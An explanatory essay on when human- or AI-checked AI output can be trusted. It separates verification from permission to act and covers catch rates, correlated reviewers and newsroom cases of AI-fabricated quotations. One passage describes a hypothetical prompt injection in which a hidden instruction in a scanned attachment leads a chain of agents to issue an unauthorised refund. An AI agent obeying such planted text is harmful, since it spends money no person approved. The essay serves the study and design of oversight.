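# When a checked AI output can be trusted, and which check decides what may act

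## Signals, checks and permission to act

Human review of AI output means having a person examine what an AI system produces before anyone relies or acts on it. Newsrooms review drafts this way, hospitals review scans that software has flagged, programmers review machine-written code, and public agencies review decisions about benefits and grades. People who worry about AI errors are usually told that someone checks the output. How much that should reassure them depends on what the reviewer looked at and whether the reviewer's refusal would have stopped the output from being used.

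In an invented example, a weather service expects gusts of 110 km/h along its coast from six in the evening. A language model (an AI model trained on large amounts of text to write, translate or summarise) turns the forecast into a four-sentence warning telling people in three named coastal districts to stay indoors. At four o'clock, the duty officer compares the draft with the forecast and approves it. At half past five, software sends it to every phone in those districts.

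Whether the warning is correct, whether anyone has established that it is, and who may send it are separate questions, though people who say "a human reviews it" tend to answer all three at once. The draft may be right even if the officer never opened it. The officer may check it carefully and still approve a warning that turns out false because the storm veers north an hour later. A trainee may establish beyond reasonable doubt that the warning is right without having the authority to send it to two hundred thousand people.

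A *signal* is an AI output that someone offers as evidence and that has no authority of its own. The model's draft, a risk score, a flag on a scan and a proposed refund are all signals. A signal becomes a *trusted signal* when later people or systems rely on it without checking it. "Trusted" describes how they treat the signal, whether or not it deserves that trust. If a colleague copies the three districts from the draft into a road-closure notice without opening the forecast, the list of districts is a trusted signal, even if nobody has checked it.

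*Editorial verification* means checking an output's substance against sources, done by someone who can approve, change or reject the output. A spell-check doesn't qualify because it doesn't examine substance, and a second reading for plausibility doesn't qualify because it uses no source. Review by a colleague who can only leave comments doesn't qualify either, because that colleague can't reject the output. The *verification gate* is the step that decides whether an output is correct enough to rely on. The *action gate* is the step that decides whether a person or program may take an action, such as publishing an article, sending a message, merging code into the shared product, paying money or executing a command.

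### Who can stop the message

In a small weather service, one officer may confirm that a warning is correct and approve its release with a single click. Nobody can then tell from a log of clicks which of the two the officer had in mind. A larger service might have the officer check the text and a shift manager release it. The manager can have good reasons to hold back a correct warning. For instance, the neighbouring region may have already sent one to the same phones.

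The action gate can also be a program. Suppose the dispatch software looks for the officer's approval, counts the districts, and blocks any message that goes to more than three. This is a *fixed rule*, a limit that ordinary software enforces the same way whatever the AI says. If a storm hits four districts, the rule may block a message that should go to all of them. The service could instead use a *classifier*, a model that sorts items into categories, here messages to allow and messages to block. A classifier can respond to wording that no rule-writer foresaw, but it can also make unexpected mistakes.

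When an action passes through several steps, the last step that can stop it decides whether it happens, even if the organisation chart gives that authority to someone else. You can find this step by imagining a refusal at each one and tracing what happens next. If the officer's "no" keeps the warning off people's phones, the officer has a veto. If the software sends every draft after ten minutes without a reply, an officer who is away has in effect approved it, and the timer controls the action gate. An officer's "yes" is only advice as long as the manager or the program can still refuse.

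Some organisations have set up reviewers without the power to block a decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied, so it could not have changed the grades even if it had correctly identified every flaw.

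The difference between the gates matters more when the AI system can act for itself. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum background* defines such systems as working "within defined permissions and constraints". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* lists unauthorised actions and unclear permissions among the main risks, along with poor output.

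Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a made-up case in which an Indian revenue office runs three agents. One reads citizens' grievances, one drafts the response, and one can issue refunds of up to 5,000 rupees. A scanned attachment contains an instruction, invisible to human readers, to refund 5,000 rupees. The first agent faithfully summarises the attachment, the second treats the summary as part of the file and requests the refund, and the third can pay it. Every component works as designed, but the office is about to pay a refund that no human decided to make.

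Their remedy is to treat output, decision and action as separate events with separate controls. In the repaired system, an agent can pass on only the rights it holds. The drafting agent has no right to pay, so its request for a payment fails, and no classifier has to detect the trick. This rule is a good control on the action gate, but it does nothing for the verification gate. If the drafting agent had held the right to pay, the rule would have let through a refund to somebody who was not owed one. The book's "decision" does not provide verification either, since it means only that the planning part of an agent has adopted a piece of text, verified or not, as its next step.

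How strict the action gate should be depends partly on whether anyone can undo the action. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, asks organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. The storm warning counts as irreversible because, by the time the service sends a correction, people have read the first message and some have turned their cars round.

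### What an approval covers

The duty officer approved one version of the text, for one use, on the points the officer examined. The approval doesn't cover any other version, use or point, although it usually stays attached to the document.

The first question is whether the version being sent is the one the officer approved. After the officer approves the draft, someone may ask the model to shorten it for small screens, and the model may drop the names of the districts. The record would still show an approval, but of a different warning. The dispatch software can easily prevent this by comparing the outgoing text with the approved text and blocking the message if they differ.

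A change in the world is harder to catch because the text stays the same. The officer approved the warning at four and the software sent it at half past five, but a new forecast may have arrived in between. Similarly, Darapaneni and colleagues describe an agent that checks its permission at the first step of a task and acts at the fifth, when the permission may no longer hold. Security engineers call this a gap between "time of check" and "time of use". The book reports that software frameworks for building agents rarely repeat the check.

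Reuse is a subtler problem. Suppose the officer was unsure about the third district and left it in to be safe. That is sensible for a phone message, where a false alarm keeps people indoors for an evening. Then a railway feeds the same list to a program that halts trains, or a hospital uses it to decide which ambulances to move. The list is the same, but the consequences of an error have changed, and so has what counts as "correct enough". The officer never judged the list by the new standard, so the approval doesn't cover the new use until someone does.

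It also matters which points a check examines. Language models produce *hallucinations*, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as inaccurate or misleading information that a system presents as factual. An officer may compare the wind speeds and hours with the forecast but never ring the shelter's telephone number, which the model added at the end and may have invented.

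*'Whata Bod'*, a January 2026 Washington Post story by Mellen, describes a similar case in the United States. A National Weather Service office in Montana posted a wind map of Camas Prairie, Idaho, with towns that do not exist. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod", to the south, escaping the stronger gusts. The agency confirmed that a local office had used AI to make the base map. A meteorologist whom Mellen interviewed pointed out that a botched graphic does not show that the science behind a forecast is wrong. Sound wind figures likewise do not show that the rest of the map is right, so a forecaster who checked only the figures and found them sound would have approved it.

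In the extreme case, the reviewer examines no points and approves because the machine is usually right. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to miss problems the system doesn't flag, instead of checking for oneself. EDPS holds that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated.

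### In, on and over the loop

People often describe the reviewer's position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, produces an output and acts. Bengio and colleagues define a human *in* the loop as one who reviews and approves each action before it happens, and the Australian Government's *Key terms* also gives that human the final decision. A human *on* the loop, in the Australian definition, supervises a system that runs by itself and intervenes when needed. In the storm case, an officer in the loop has to click before any warning goes out, while an officer on the loop watches warnings go out and can halt the system or send a correction.

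The meaning of *over* the loop is less settled. *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, uses it for a supervisor who can take over when the AI encounters something unexpected, with satellite navigation as an example. That is roughly what the Australians mean by "on". Weather forecasters have used the phrase more specifically. *A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)* (Rose, Eck and colleagues, 2015) describes how the company stopped having forecasters edit the computer's forecast before publication, a step that had added at least two hours. The new system allowed zero seconds for them to validate it. Forecasters instead draw an area on a map and attach limits or comments, which the system applies whenever a customer requests a forecast.

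After the change, one forecaster who had needed up to two hours to finish a forecast for a third of the country felt confident in about thirty minutes. Forecasts of temperature and rain also improved year on year, though Rose and colleagues credit much of that to a better core forecasting system. But forecasters could no longer hold a forecast back. One wrote that new data could change the forecast and leave it uncorrected for half an hour or more. Another complained that, although forecasters had a tool for making corrections, the company discouraged, and in some cases forbade, those that spoiled the look of its maps.

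The Weather Company's *The human intelligence behind the forecast* advertises a "human-over-the-loop" approach, in which more than a hundred meteorologists work alongside the models. The company abbreviates "over the loop" as HOTL, but the Australian glossary uses the same abbreviation for "on the loop." It is safer to ask whether the system waits for the person before acting. If it doesn't, the action doesn't require the person's approval, whichever term is used.

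### The work that automation leaves to people

A person whose approval isn't needed before a system acts is left to monitor it, and people are bad at monitoring. In *Ironies of Automation*, an early paper on this problem that dealt mainly with process plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the ones they cannot. The operator then mostly monitors the machine and takes over when it fails.

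Monitoring fails because people lose attention. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

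Bainbridge called monitoring the computer "an impossible task", and better attention would not solve the problem. The plant uses a computer because it makes these decisions faster and better than the operator and takes more factors into account. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. When the two disagree, it is unclear whose judgement should win, since the firm installed the computer because human judgement fell short.

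Only some of this applies to the duty officer. An officer in the loop can compare each sentence of a four-sentence warning with the forecast, because the text doesn't change during the check as the continuous process did for Bainbridge's operators. The half-hour limit applies far more directly to an officer on or over the loop, who watches hundreds of routine messages. The problem of whose judgement should prevail also applies wherever the model is better than its reviewer at the task under review. A later case-study review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, looked at three technology-heavy domains and found that the ironies remained even though machines had become faster and more reliable.

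Bainbridge's point about taking over may be the most awkward for weather services. Operators' skills decay without use, but they have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, so the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training. Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, expect that as automated guidance improves, US government forecasters will probably end up editing forecasts only for high-impact events. Errors do the most harm in those events, and forecasters would come to them with little recent practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, giving them time on a simulator. For the duty officer, working by hand would mean writing some ordinary warnings from scratch.

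## How much an approval tells you

A duty officer who is out of practice may get worse at spotting bad warnings, but the approvals in the log will look the same. An approval is evidence that a warning is sound only if the officer would probably have rejected a faulty one. An officer who approves everything also approves all the sound warnings, so nobody can tell from a long record of approved warnings that turned out fine whether the officer checked them carefully or not at all.

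People who rely on checked outputs want to know the *residual error rate*, the share of approved outputs that are faulty. It depends on p, the share of outputs that are faulty before checking, and on two rates that describe how good the check is. The *catch rate*, d, is the share of faulty outputs that the check rejects. The *false rejection rate*, f, is the share of sound outputs that it rejects.

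Suppose the model drafts 1,000 warnings and p is 10%, so 100 are faulty and 900 are sound. A careful officer has a catch rate of 90% and a false rejection rate of 5%. This officer rejects 90 of the faulty drafts and lets 10 through, and rejects 45 of the sound drafts and approves 855. That makes 865 approvals, of which 10, or about 1.2%, are faulty. In general, a share p(1 − d) of all drafts is faulty but wins approval, and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) is sound and wins approval, so:

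residual error rate = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

A lax officer catches 15% of the faulty drafts and rejects 3% of the sound ones. Out of a thousand drafts, this officer approves 85 faulty ones and 873 sound ones. About 8.9% of the approved drafts are therefore faulty, only slightly below the 10% there would be without any check.

### The strength of an approval

The formula is simpler in odds. Before the check, the odds that a draft is faulty are p to (1 − p), or 1 to 9 in the example. An approval multiplies those odds by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is the chance that a faulty draft gets through divided by the chance that a sound one does. The lower this ratio, the stronger the approval. The careful officer's ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, which lowers the odds to roughly 1 to 86. The lax officer's ratio of about 0.88 lowers them only to roughly 1 to 10.

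A ratio of 1 means that the approval is worthless as evidence. *Rubber-stamping*, which is approving so regularly that approval no longer depends on whether the output is sound, has this ratio. An officer who rejects a fifth of all drafts at random also has a ratio of 0.8/0.8, or 1, despite rejecting more drafts than the careful officer does. The ratio exceeds 1 if an officer approves fluent drafts and rejects clumsy ones, and the fluent ones are more often wrong. An approved draft is then more likely to be wrong than a rejected one.

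Doctors use the same number, which they call the "negative likelihood ratio", to judge how much a negative test should reassure a patient. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, explain it as the factor by which a test result changes the odds under Bayes' theorem. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough guide in which a ratio below 0.1 means a large and often conclusive decrease in the likelihood of disease, and one between 0.5 and 1 means a minimal decrease. The careful officer's ratio narrowly misses the first range, and the lax officer's falls in the second.

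*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers approved or refused actions that an AI agent proposed. Half the actions broke a restriction the user had set, for example by sending an auditor a file that the agent had built from data it was not supposed to share. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the forbidden actions and 91.7% of the legitimate ones, a forbidden-to-legitimate ratio of 0.60. Another group saw the user's restriction, the earlier steps and a statement of what the action would bring about. They approved 24.2% of the forbidden actions and 85.8% of the legitimate ones, a ratio of 0.28. The odds that an approved action was legitimate were about twice as high in this group. Each group had only 20 people, so both ratios are rough.

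Even so, 29 of the second group's 132 approvals, or 22%, were for forbidden actions. Half of all the proposals were forbidden. If p were 10%, the same ratio would leave about 3%. A low p can also make a bad reviewer look good. If only 1% of drafts are faulty, the lax officer's residual error rate is 0.9%, which is lower than the careful officer's rate when 10% are faulty. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on choosing which AI answers to send for review, derives a related identity and concludes that residual risks should be compared on the same set of outputs.

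False rejections hardly affect the residual error rate. If the careful officer's f rose from 5% to 35%, the rate would rise only from 1.2% to 1.7%, but the officer would reject 315 sound drafts instead of 45. These extra rejections matter when rejected outputs go back for revision. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a language model reviewing its own answers caught more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and final accuracy did not significantly improve. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

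### When a second check adds little

Organisations that don't trust one check often add another. Suppose the duty officer and the shift manager each miss 20% of faulty warnings. If their misses are independent, the manager misses 20% of the ones the officer missed, so together they miss 4%. If the manager tends to miss the same warnings as the officer, together they miss more than 4%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the exact relationship. Let the two checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the faulty outputs, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. They then jointly miss:

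m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

With both miss rates at 20% and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the officer and the manager both miss a fault is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. Three times as many faulty warnings get through as if their misses were independent. Out of every 20 faults that the officer misses, the manager catches 8 instead of 16, although each still misses 20% of faults overall.

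Two checkers' errors can be correlated because they rely on the same source. If the officer and the manager both compare the draft with the same forecast, both will approve a warning that repeats a mistake in the forecast. To have a chance of catching the mistake, the manager would have to look at something else, such as readings from coastal weather stations.

AI checkers can make the same mistakes because they are the same model or were built in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

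Picking a checker from another developer doesn't help much. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same claims and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a different way of reading the verdicts it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is possible because, in the formula, that share also depends on each model's own miss rate, and a less correlated partner may miss more false claims.

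Adding more checkers helps only up to a limit when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on judging how one sentence bears on another, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics, k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ], converts k votes with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent votes. By this formula, the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

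Correlation also arises when the second reader has seen the first one's verdict. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the mammograms of 1.1 million women in England, each read by two people. When the first reader wanted to call a woman back for tests, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the first verdict was hidden and in 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, hiding the verdict made almost no difference. Seeing the first verdict therefore seems to have increased agreement on alarms more than on misses, though the screening centres differed in other ways that may account for part of the gap.

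Medication checks in hospitals are a starker case. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse's check for 3,563 of them. The first nurse told the second something that could influence the check in 92.5% of those cases, and the check was independent in only 1.0%. The required double-checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The data leave room for a modest benefit, but the checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, which is a lot of time for a benefit that small. A hospital that audited its paperwork might still have judged the checks satisfactory. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* that research in this field often counts a documented second check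 as compliance, whether or not it was independent.

When either of two independent reviewers can reject a draft, they reject more sound drafts than one reviewer would. If each rejects 5% of sound drafts, together they reject almost 10%. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first readers of 99,013 mammograms found 616 cancers. Second readers, who couldn't see the first verdicts, recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers among them. Whether finding those 82 cancers justifies 530 needless recalls is a medical judgement that can't be made from the catch rate alone.

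### Measuring the catch rate

Review logs record only the faults that reviewers caught, but d also depends on the faults they missed, so an organisation has to find some of those another way.

The most direct way to test a reviewer is to plant errors and count how many it catches. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something instead of inserting a mistake. A weather service could run the same test by putting a wrong district into one draft in fifty, as long as a fixed rule stops every planted draft at the action gate.

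Testing a checker with planted errors assumes that they resemble real ones, and Litvak doesn't know how closely they match those in ordinary papers. The match matters because catch rates vary so much by type of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the Stanford Agentic Reviewer caught 53.3% of the numerical errors planted in astrophysics papers and 8.9% of the citation errors. Its overall catch rate of 40.7% therefore depends on the mix of error types the experimenters chose. These tests also can't measure the false rejection rate, which requires outputs known to be sound.

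Blind re-review uses real faults instead. Suppose an officer has approved 900 drafts and rejected 100. A more expert colleague re-examines a random 100 of the approvals and all the rejections, without knowing which are which. The colleague finds faults in 5 of the sampled approvals, which implies about 45 faulty drafts among all 900. The colleague also confirms that 60 of the rejected drafts were faulty. The officer caught 60 of about 105 faulty drafts, so the catch rate d is about 57%. The other 40 rejections were mistakes, which makes f about 4.5%. If the colleague had re-examined only approvals, we could have estimated the residual error rate of 5%, but not d or f.

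This assumes that the sample is large enough and that the colleague is right. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a re-check of 40 verdicts on AI code review that found no disagreements. The true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 7%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take around 300 verdicts without a disagreement. The re-checker was another AI model, so it may have made the same errors as the original. Mistakes in the reference answers can also make a reviewer look worse than it is. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers seemed to reject 10.6% of correct programs, but the figure was 3.7% on a set with corrected labels, because many of the supposedly correct programs were defective.

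The remaining method, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals and needs no reference answers. Suppose two proofreaders work through a long report separately. The first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second reader's 15 errors serve as a test for the first reader, who found 12 of them, or 80%. If the first reader also found 80% of all the errors, the report has 25 in total, since 20 is 80% of 25. The two lists contain 23 different errors, so about two remain. By the same reasoning, the second reader's catch rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

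If one reader finds a errors, the other finds b, and c of them are on both lists, the total number of errors is about ab/c. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, credits this estimate to the mathematician George Pólya. For small counts, statisticians prefer Chapman's version, (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1, which gives 24.8 here and still produces an estimate when the lists have no errors in common.

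Capture–recapture assumes that the readers work independently and that all errors are about equally easy to find. Suppose the report contains another 15 errors so subtle that neither reader would ever notice them. The two lists and the estimate of 25 would stay the same, but the true total would be 40 and the first reader's catch rate would be 50%. Litvak's seven omissions were errors of this kind. The formula can be tested on data from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), where the total is known. Of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, people caught 143 and a classifier caught 937, with 137 caught by both. The formula gives a total of 978, about 7% too low.

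Someone also has to match the lists correctly. Counting one error as two makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares this to the "ghost" animals that ecologists create when they misread a genetic sample. The method's worst flaw may be that its failures are invisible. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used it to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from every log. In one simulation, the logs lost 20% more of the actions that another record couldn't show. The method's 95% confidence intervals then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, yet they were barely wider than before.

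### Figures that look like a catch rate

The approval rate is easy to collect but almost useless for estimating d. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding tool. If one prompt in a hundred were faulty, an excellent reviewer who rejected 95% of the faulty prompts (d) and 2% of the sound ones (f) would approve about 97% overall, the same as somebody who rejected 3% at random.

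The number of review rounds is no better as evidence. A report approved in the fifth round has had four rejections and one approval, and if the text changed each time, only the last check applied to the final version. If the text did not change, the approval is weaker evidence, because each extra round gave the reviewers another chance to miss a fault. If an author keeps resubmitting a faulty draft unchanged, and each officer has an independent 10% chance of missing the fault, the draft is more likely than not to be approved within seven attempts.

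The number of errors found is also a poor measure, because it doesn't show how many were missed. Reviewers who find 20 errors may have caught 20 out of 25 or 20 out of 200. If the count falls from one month to the next, the drafts may have improved or the reviewers may have grown tired. When the number of drafts grows faster than the time available to read them, reviewers can find more errors while catching a smaller share of the total.

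### How many errors are acceptable

Weather forecasters have a rule for acting on uncertain information. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, which the user should take whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds 10%. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) gives the general rule that expected expense is lowest if the user acts only when the probability exceeds C/L, the cost of the precaution divided by the loss.

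The duty officer was unsure about the third coastal district. If the chance of dangerous gusts there is 30%, and an evening indoors harms people a tenth as much as an unannounced storm would, the officer should include the district, even though the warning will probably be a false alarm there. If halting trains costs a railway half as much as the damage it prevents, the railway's threshold is 50%, so it should keep running trains on the same forecast. The two kinds of mistake also have different limits, which a single acceptable error rate for the warning would hide. For the phone message, the service can tolerate a 90% chance that a listed district didn't need the warning, but only a 10% chance that an unlisted district did.

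The limit should be somewhat stricter if false alarms lead people to ignore the next message. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith include a compliance rate (the probability that people act on a warning) in the calculation. A false alarm that lowers compliance does more harm than wasting one evening.

The same reasoning applies to any approved output. Let B be the harm from holding back a sound output and H the harm from acting on a faulty one. Acting is worthwhile if the residual error rate is below B/(B + H). If a wrong refund does 99 times as much harm as a delayed one, the limit is 1%, and even the careful officer's 1.2% is too high. If the office can recover most wrong refunds, so that a wrong refund does only nine times as much harm as a delayed one, the limit is 10% and the lax officer's approval is enough.

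A correction may undo less harm than an organisation expects. In January 2025, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation alert meant for one area near a wildfire to phones across the county, which has 10 million people. According to Insurance Journal's *LA County Wildfire Alert Mistakenly Sent to Millions Due to Tech Glitch* (2025), a congressional report found that officials had coded the area correctly, but the location was never saved in the federal alert channel. No check of the alert before that point could have caught the fault. The software vendor said that a retraction followed within three minutes, in a statement quoted by the Office of Rep. Robert Garcia (2025). As with the storm warning, even that may be too late for people who act at once.

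Whether another check is worthwhile also depends on how long it takes and how much time a missed error would waste. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer checks financial statements. Looking up a line takes 3 minutes, and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Nine lookups, enough to catch every planted error, take 27 minutes, which is 4.5% of 10 hours. Checking everything therefore saves time on average if more than 4.5% of the statements contain an error. With those times, a full second check would be worthwhile after the lax officer, who leaves an error rate of 8.9%, but not after the careful one, who leaves 1.2%.

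That calculation assumes that the second check catches everything. If it catches only 40% of the remaining faults, like the manager who tended to miss the same faults as the officer, the threshold rises to about 11%, and the second check isn't worth making even after the lax officer. If the action is irreversible and an escaped fault loses 100 hours instead of ten, the threshold drops to about 1.1%, and the same 40% check is just worth making after the careful officer too.

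## What editors check, and what gets past them

The three-minute lookup in that experiment works because every figure in a financial statement can be compared with a line somewhere. A news story contains dozens of sourced claims, and a book may contain thousands, but an editor can improve and approve either without opening the sources.

Suppose a newspaper covers the coastal storm. The reporter asks an AI tool what the head of the weather service said at the press conference, and it returns: "I would rather apologise for a dry evening than for a drowned one." She did make roughly that point, in three rambling sentences, but she never used those words. The reporter pastes the line into the draft, in quotation marks. This is what each later step has to work with:

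| Step | Receives | Compares it with | Takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The tool's answer, interviews, documents | The recording, if the reporter plays it | Whatever the reporter doesn't open |
| Editor | The draft | Other coverage and the editor's own knowledge | That quotations match the recording |
| Fact-checker, if there is one | The edited draft and the reporter's material | Recordings, documents, the people quoted | That the material is genuine |
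| Lawyer, on risky stories | Passages that could lead to a lawsuit | The evidence for damaging claims | Claims that harm nobody |
| Publisher | The finished text | Usually nothing | All the earlier steps |

The line about the drowned evening makes sense and is harmless, so neither the editor nor the lawyer has a reason to question it. To check it, someone has to play the recording, and normally only the reporter or the fact-checker would do that.

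Many stories never reach a fact-checker. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a report that grew out of a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists, describes how newsrooms usually check their work. Most of what they publish is edited, and some of it also goes through legal review and a designated fact-checker. For most breaking news and deadline reporting, newsrooms ask reporters to check their own work. Fact-checkers are often junior or freelance, and colleagues can easily override them, so their objections may be only advisory. According to the report, books are rarely fact-checked.

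On deadline, the person who adds a quotation to a story is often the one who verifies it before publication, and that person may be in a hurry. At the business site Quartz, one AI-assisted reporter writes more than fifty stories a day, according to *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026). Over a ten-hour day, that leaves less than twelve minutes to write and check each story.

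The publisher controls the action gate and holds *editorial responsibility*, which is a named person or organisation's legal responsibility for what it publishes. This gives the publisher a strong motive to have somebody check the text, but it doesn't show whether anybody did.

### Five rounds of editing

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth, came out in May 2026. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says that the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and that editors and proofreaders challenged its citations. The book still had 26 quotations that did not hold up. Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and disclosed this in the acknowledgments.

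The editing did remove some AI errors. Rosenbaum mentions dead links, false DOI numbers (the permanent identifiers of academic papers) and quotations with no source. By this account, the editors caught the obvious errors but missed some that read cleanly, as one would expect from people who were mainly reading. Anyone can find a dead link without knowing the subject, but an editor has to open the source to tell a fluent fake quotation attributed to a real person from a genuine one.

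Several kinds of error survived, and different checks would have caught them. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the sections Times journalists had reviewed. Two were attributed to a book on emotions by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who said they were not in the book and were also wrong. An editor who knew the science might therefore have caught them just by reading.

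Even an editor who had read everything by Lee McIntyre, a philosopher who studies attacks on truth, could have approved the quotation attributed to him in Rosenbaum's book. It joined a phrase McIntyre had used to one that, to his knowledge, he had never used. McIntyre told the Times that the ideas fitted his work and that one might describe it the same way without quotation marks.

The quotation from Meredith Broussard, who teaches at New York University, was authentic, but it came from a 2023 radio interview. Rosenbaum's book cited it to one of Broussard's own books, where it does not appear. If an editor had emailed to ask about the quotation, Broussard could truthfully have confirmed it. Looking for the words in the cited source would have exposed this error and Barrett's two. That is also the most tedious of these checks, which may be why nobody did it.

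Rosenbaum also says that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. A quotation could therefore have been accurate when an editor traced it to its source in the first round and wrong by the third, like the storm warning that lost its districts after approval. Editors have to trace quotations after the last AI edit, or software has to flag every quotation that has changed since it was traced.

This account comes from an author defending a book, and the publisher, BenBella Books, did not respond to the Times. It is unclear whether any editor was responsible for opening the sources. The 4,000 tracked changes can't settle this, because a correct quotation stays the same whether or not an editor traces it.

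A small spot check would probably have revealed the problem. The book has more than 400 citations. Suppose it has roughly 400 quotations, including the 26 bad ones. An editor who traced 20 at random would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one bad quotation, and tracing 40 would raise that to about 94%. At ten minutes each, tracing 40 quotations would take less than seven hours, compared with the 15 months of editing that Rosenbaum describes. Finding a single invented quotation would have been reason enough to trace all of them.

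### One click from the video

A month before its story on Rosenbaum, The New York Times had made a similar mistake. On 14 April 2026 it published a quote that Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, never said. In the quote, he called members who had crossed over to the governing Liberals "turncoats" who should resign that night and stand for election again.

The newspaper told Cyca (2026), for *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, that the reporter, its Canada bureau chief, had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks. The tool supplied links to a video of a speech and what looked like transcribed quotations from it, and the reporter used the text. A correction added on 1 May described the remark as an AI summary of Poilievre's views that "A.I. rendered as a quotation" and said the reporter "should have checked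 the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned."

The summary was inaccurate in content as well as wording. The quotation that replaced it came from a speech in April, not March as the article had said. In it, the speaker argues that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties, which is different from demanding that someone resign tonight.

The correction attributes the failure to the reporter, who should have played the video, and doesn't mention what the editors did. But the newspaper's policy, as Cyca quotes it, requires any use of generative AI to begin with factual information that its journalists have vetted, and requires editors to review the result. Asking a tool what a politician said and printing the answer breaks the first requirement. The second doesn't specify what editors should compare the text with, so an editor could comply by reading a lively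 quotation from an opposition leader and approving it because it seemed in character.

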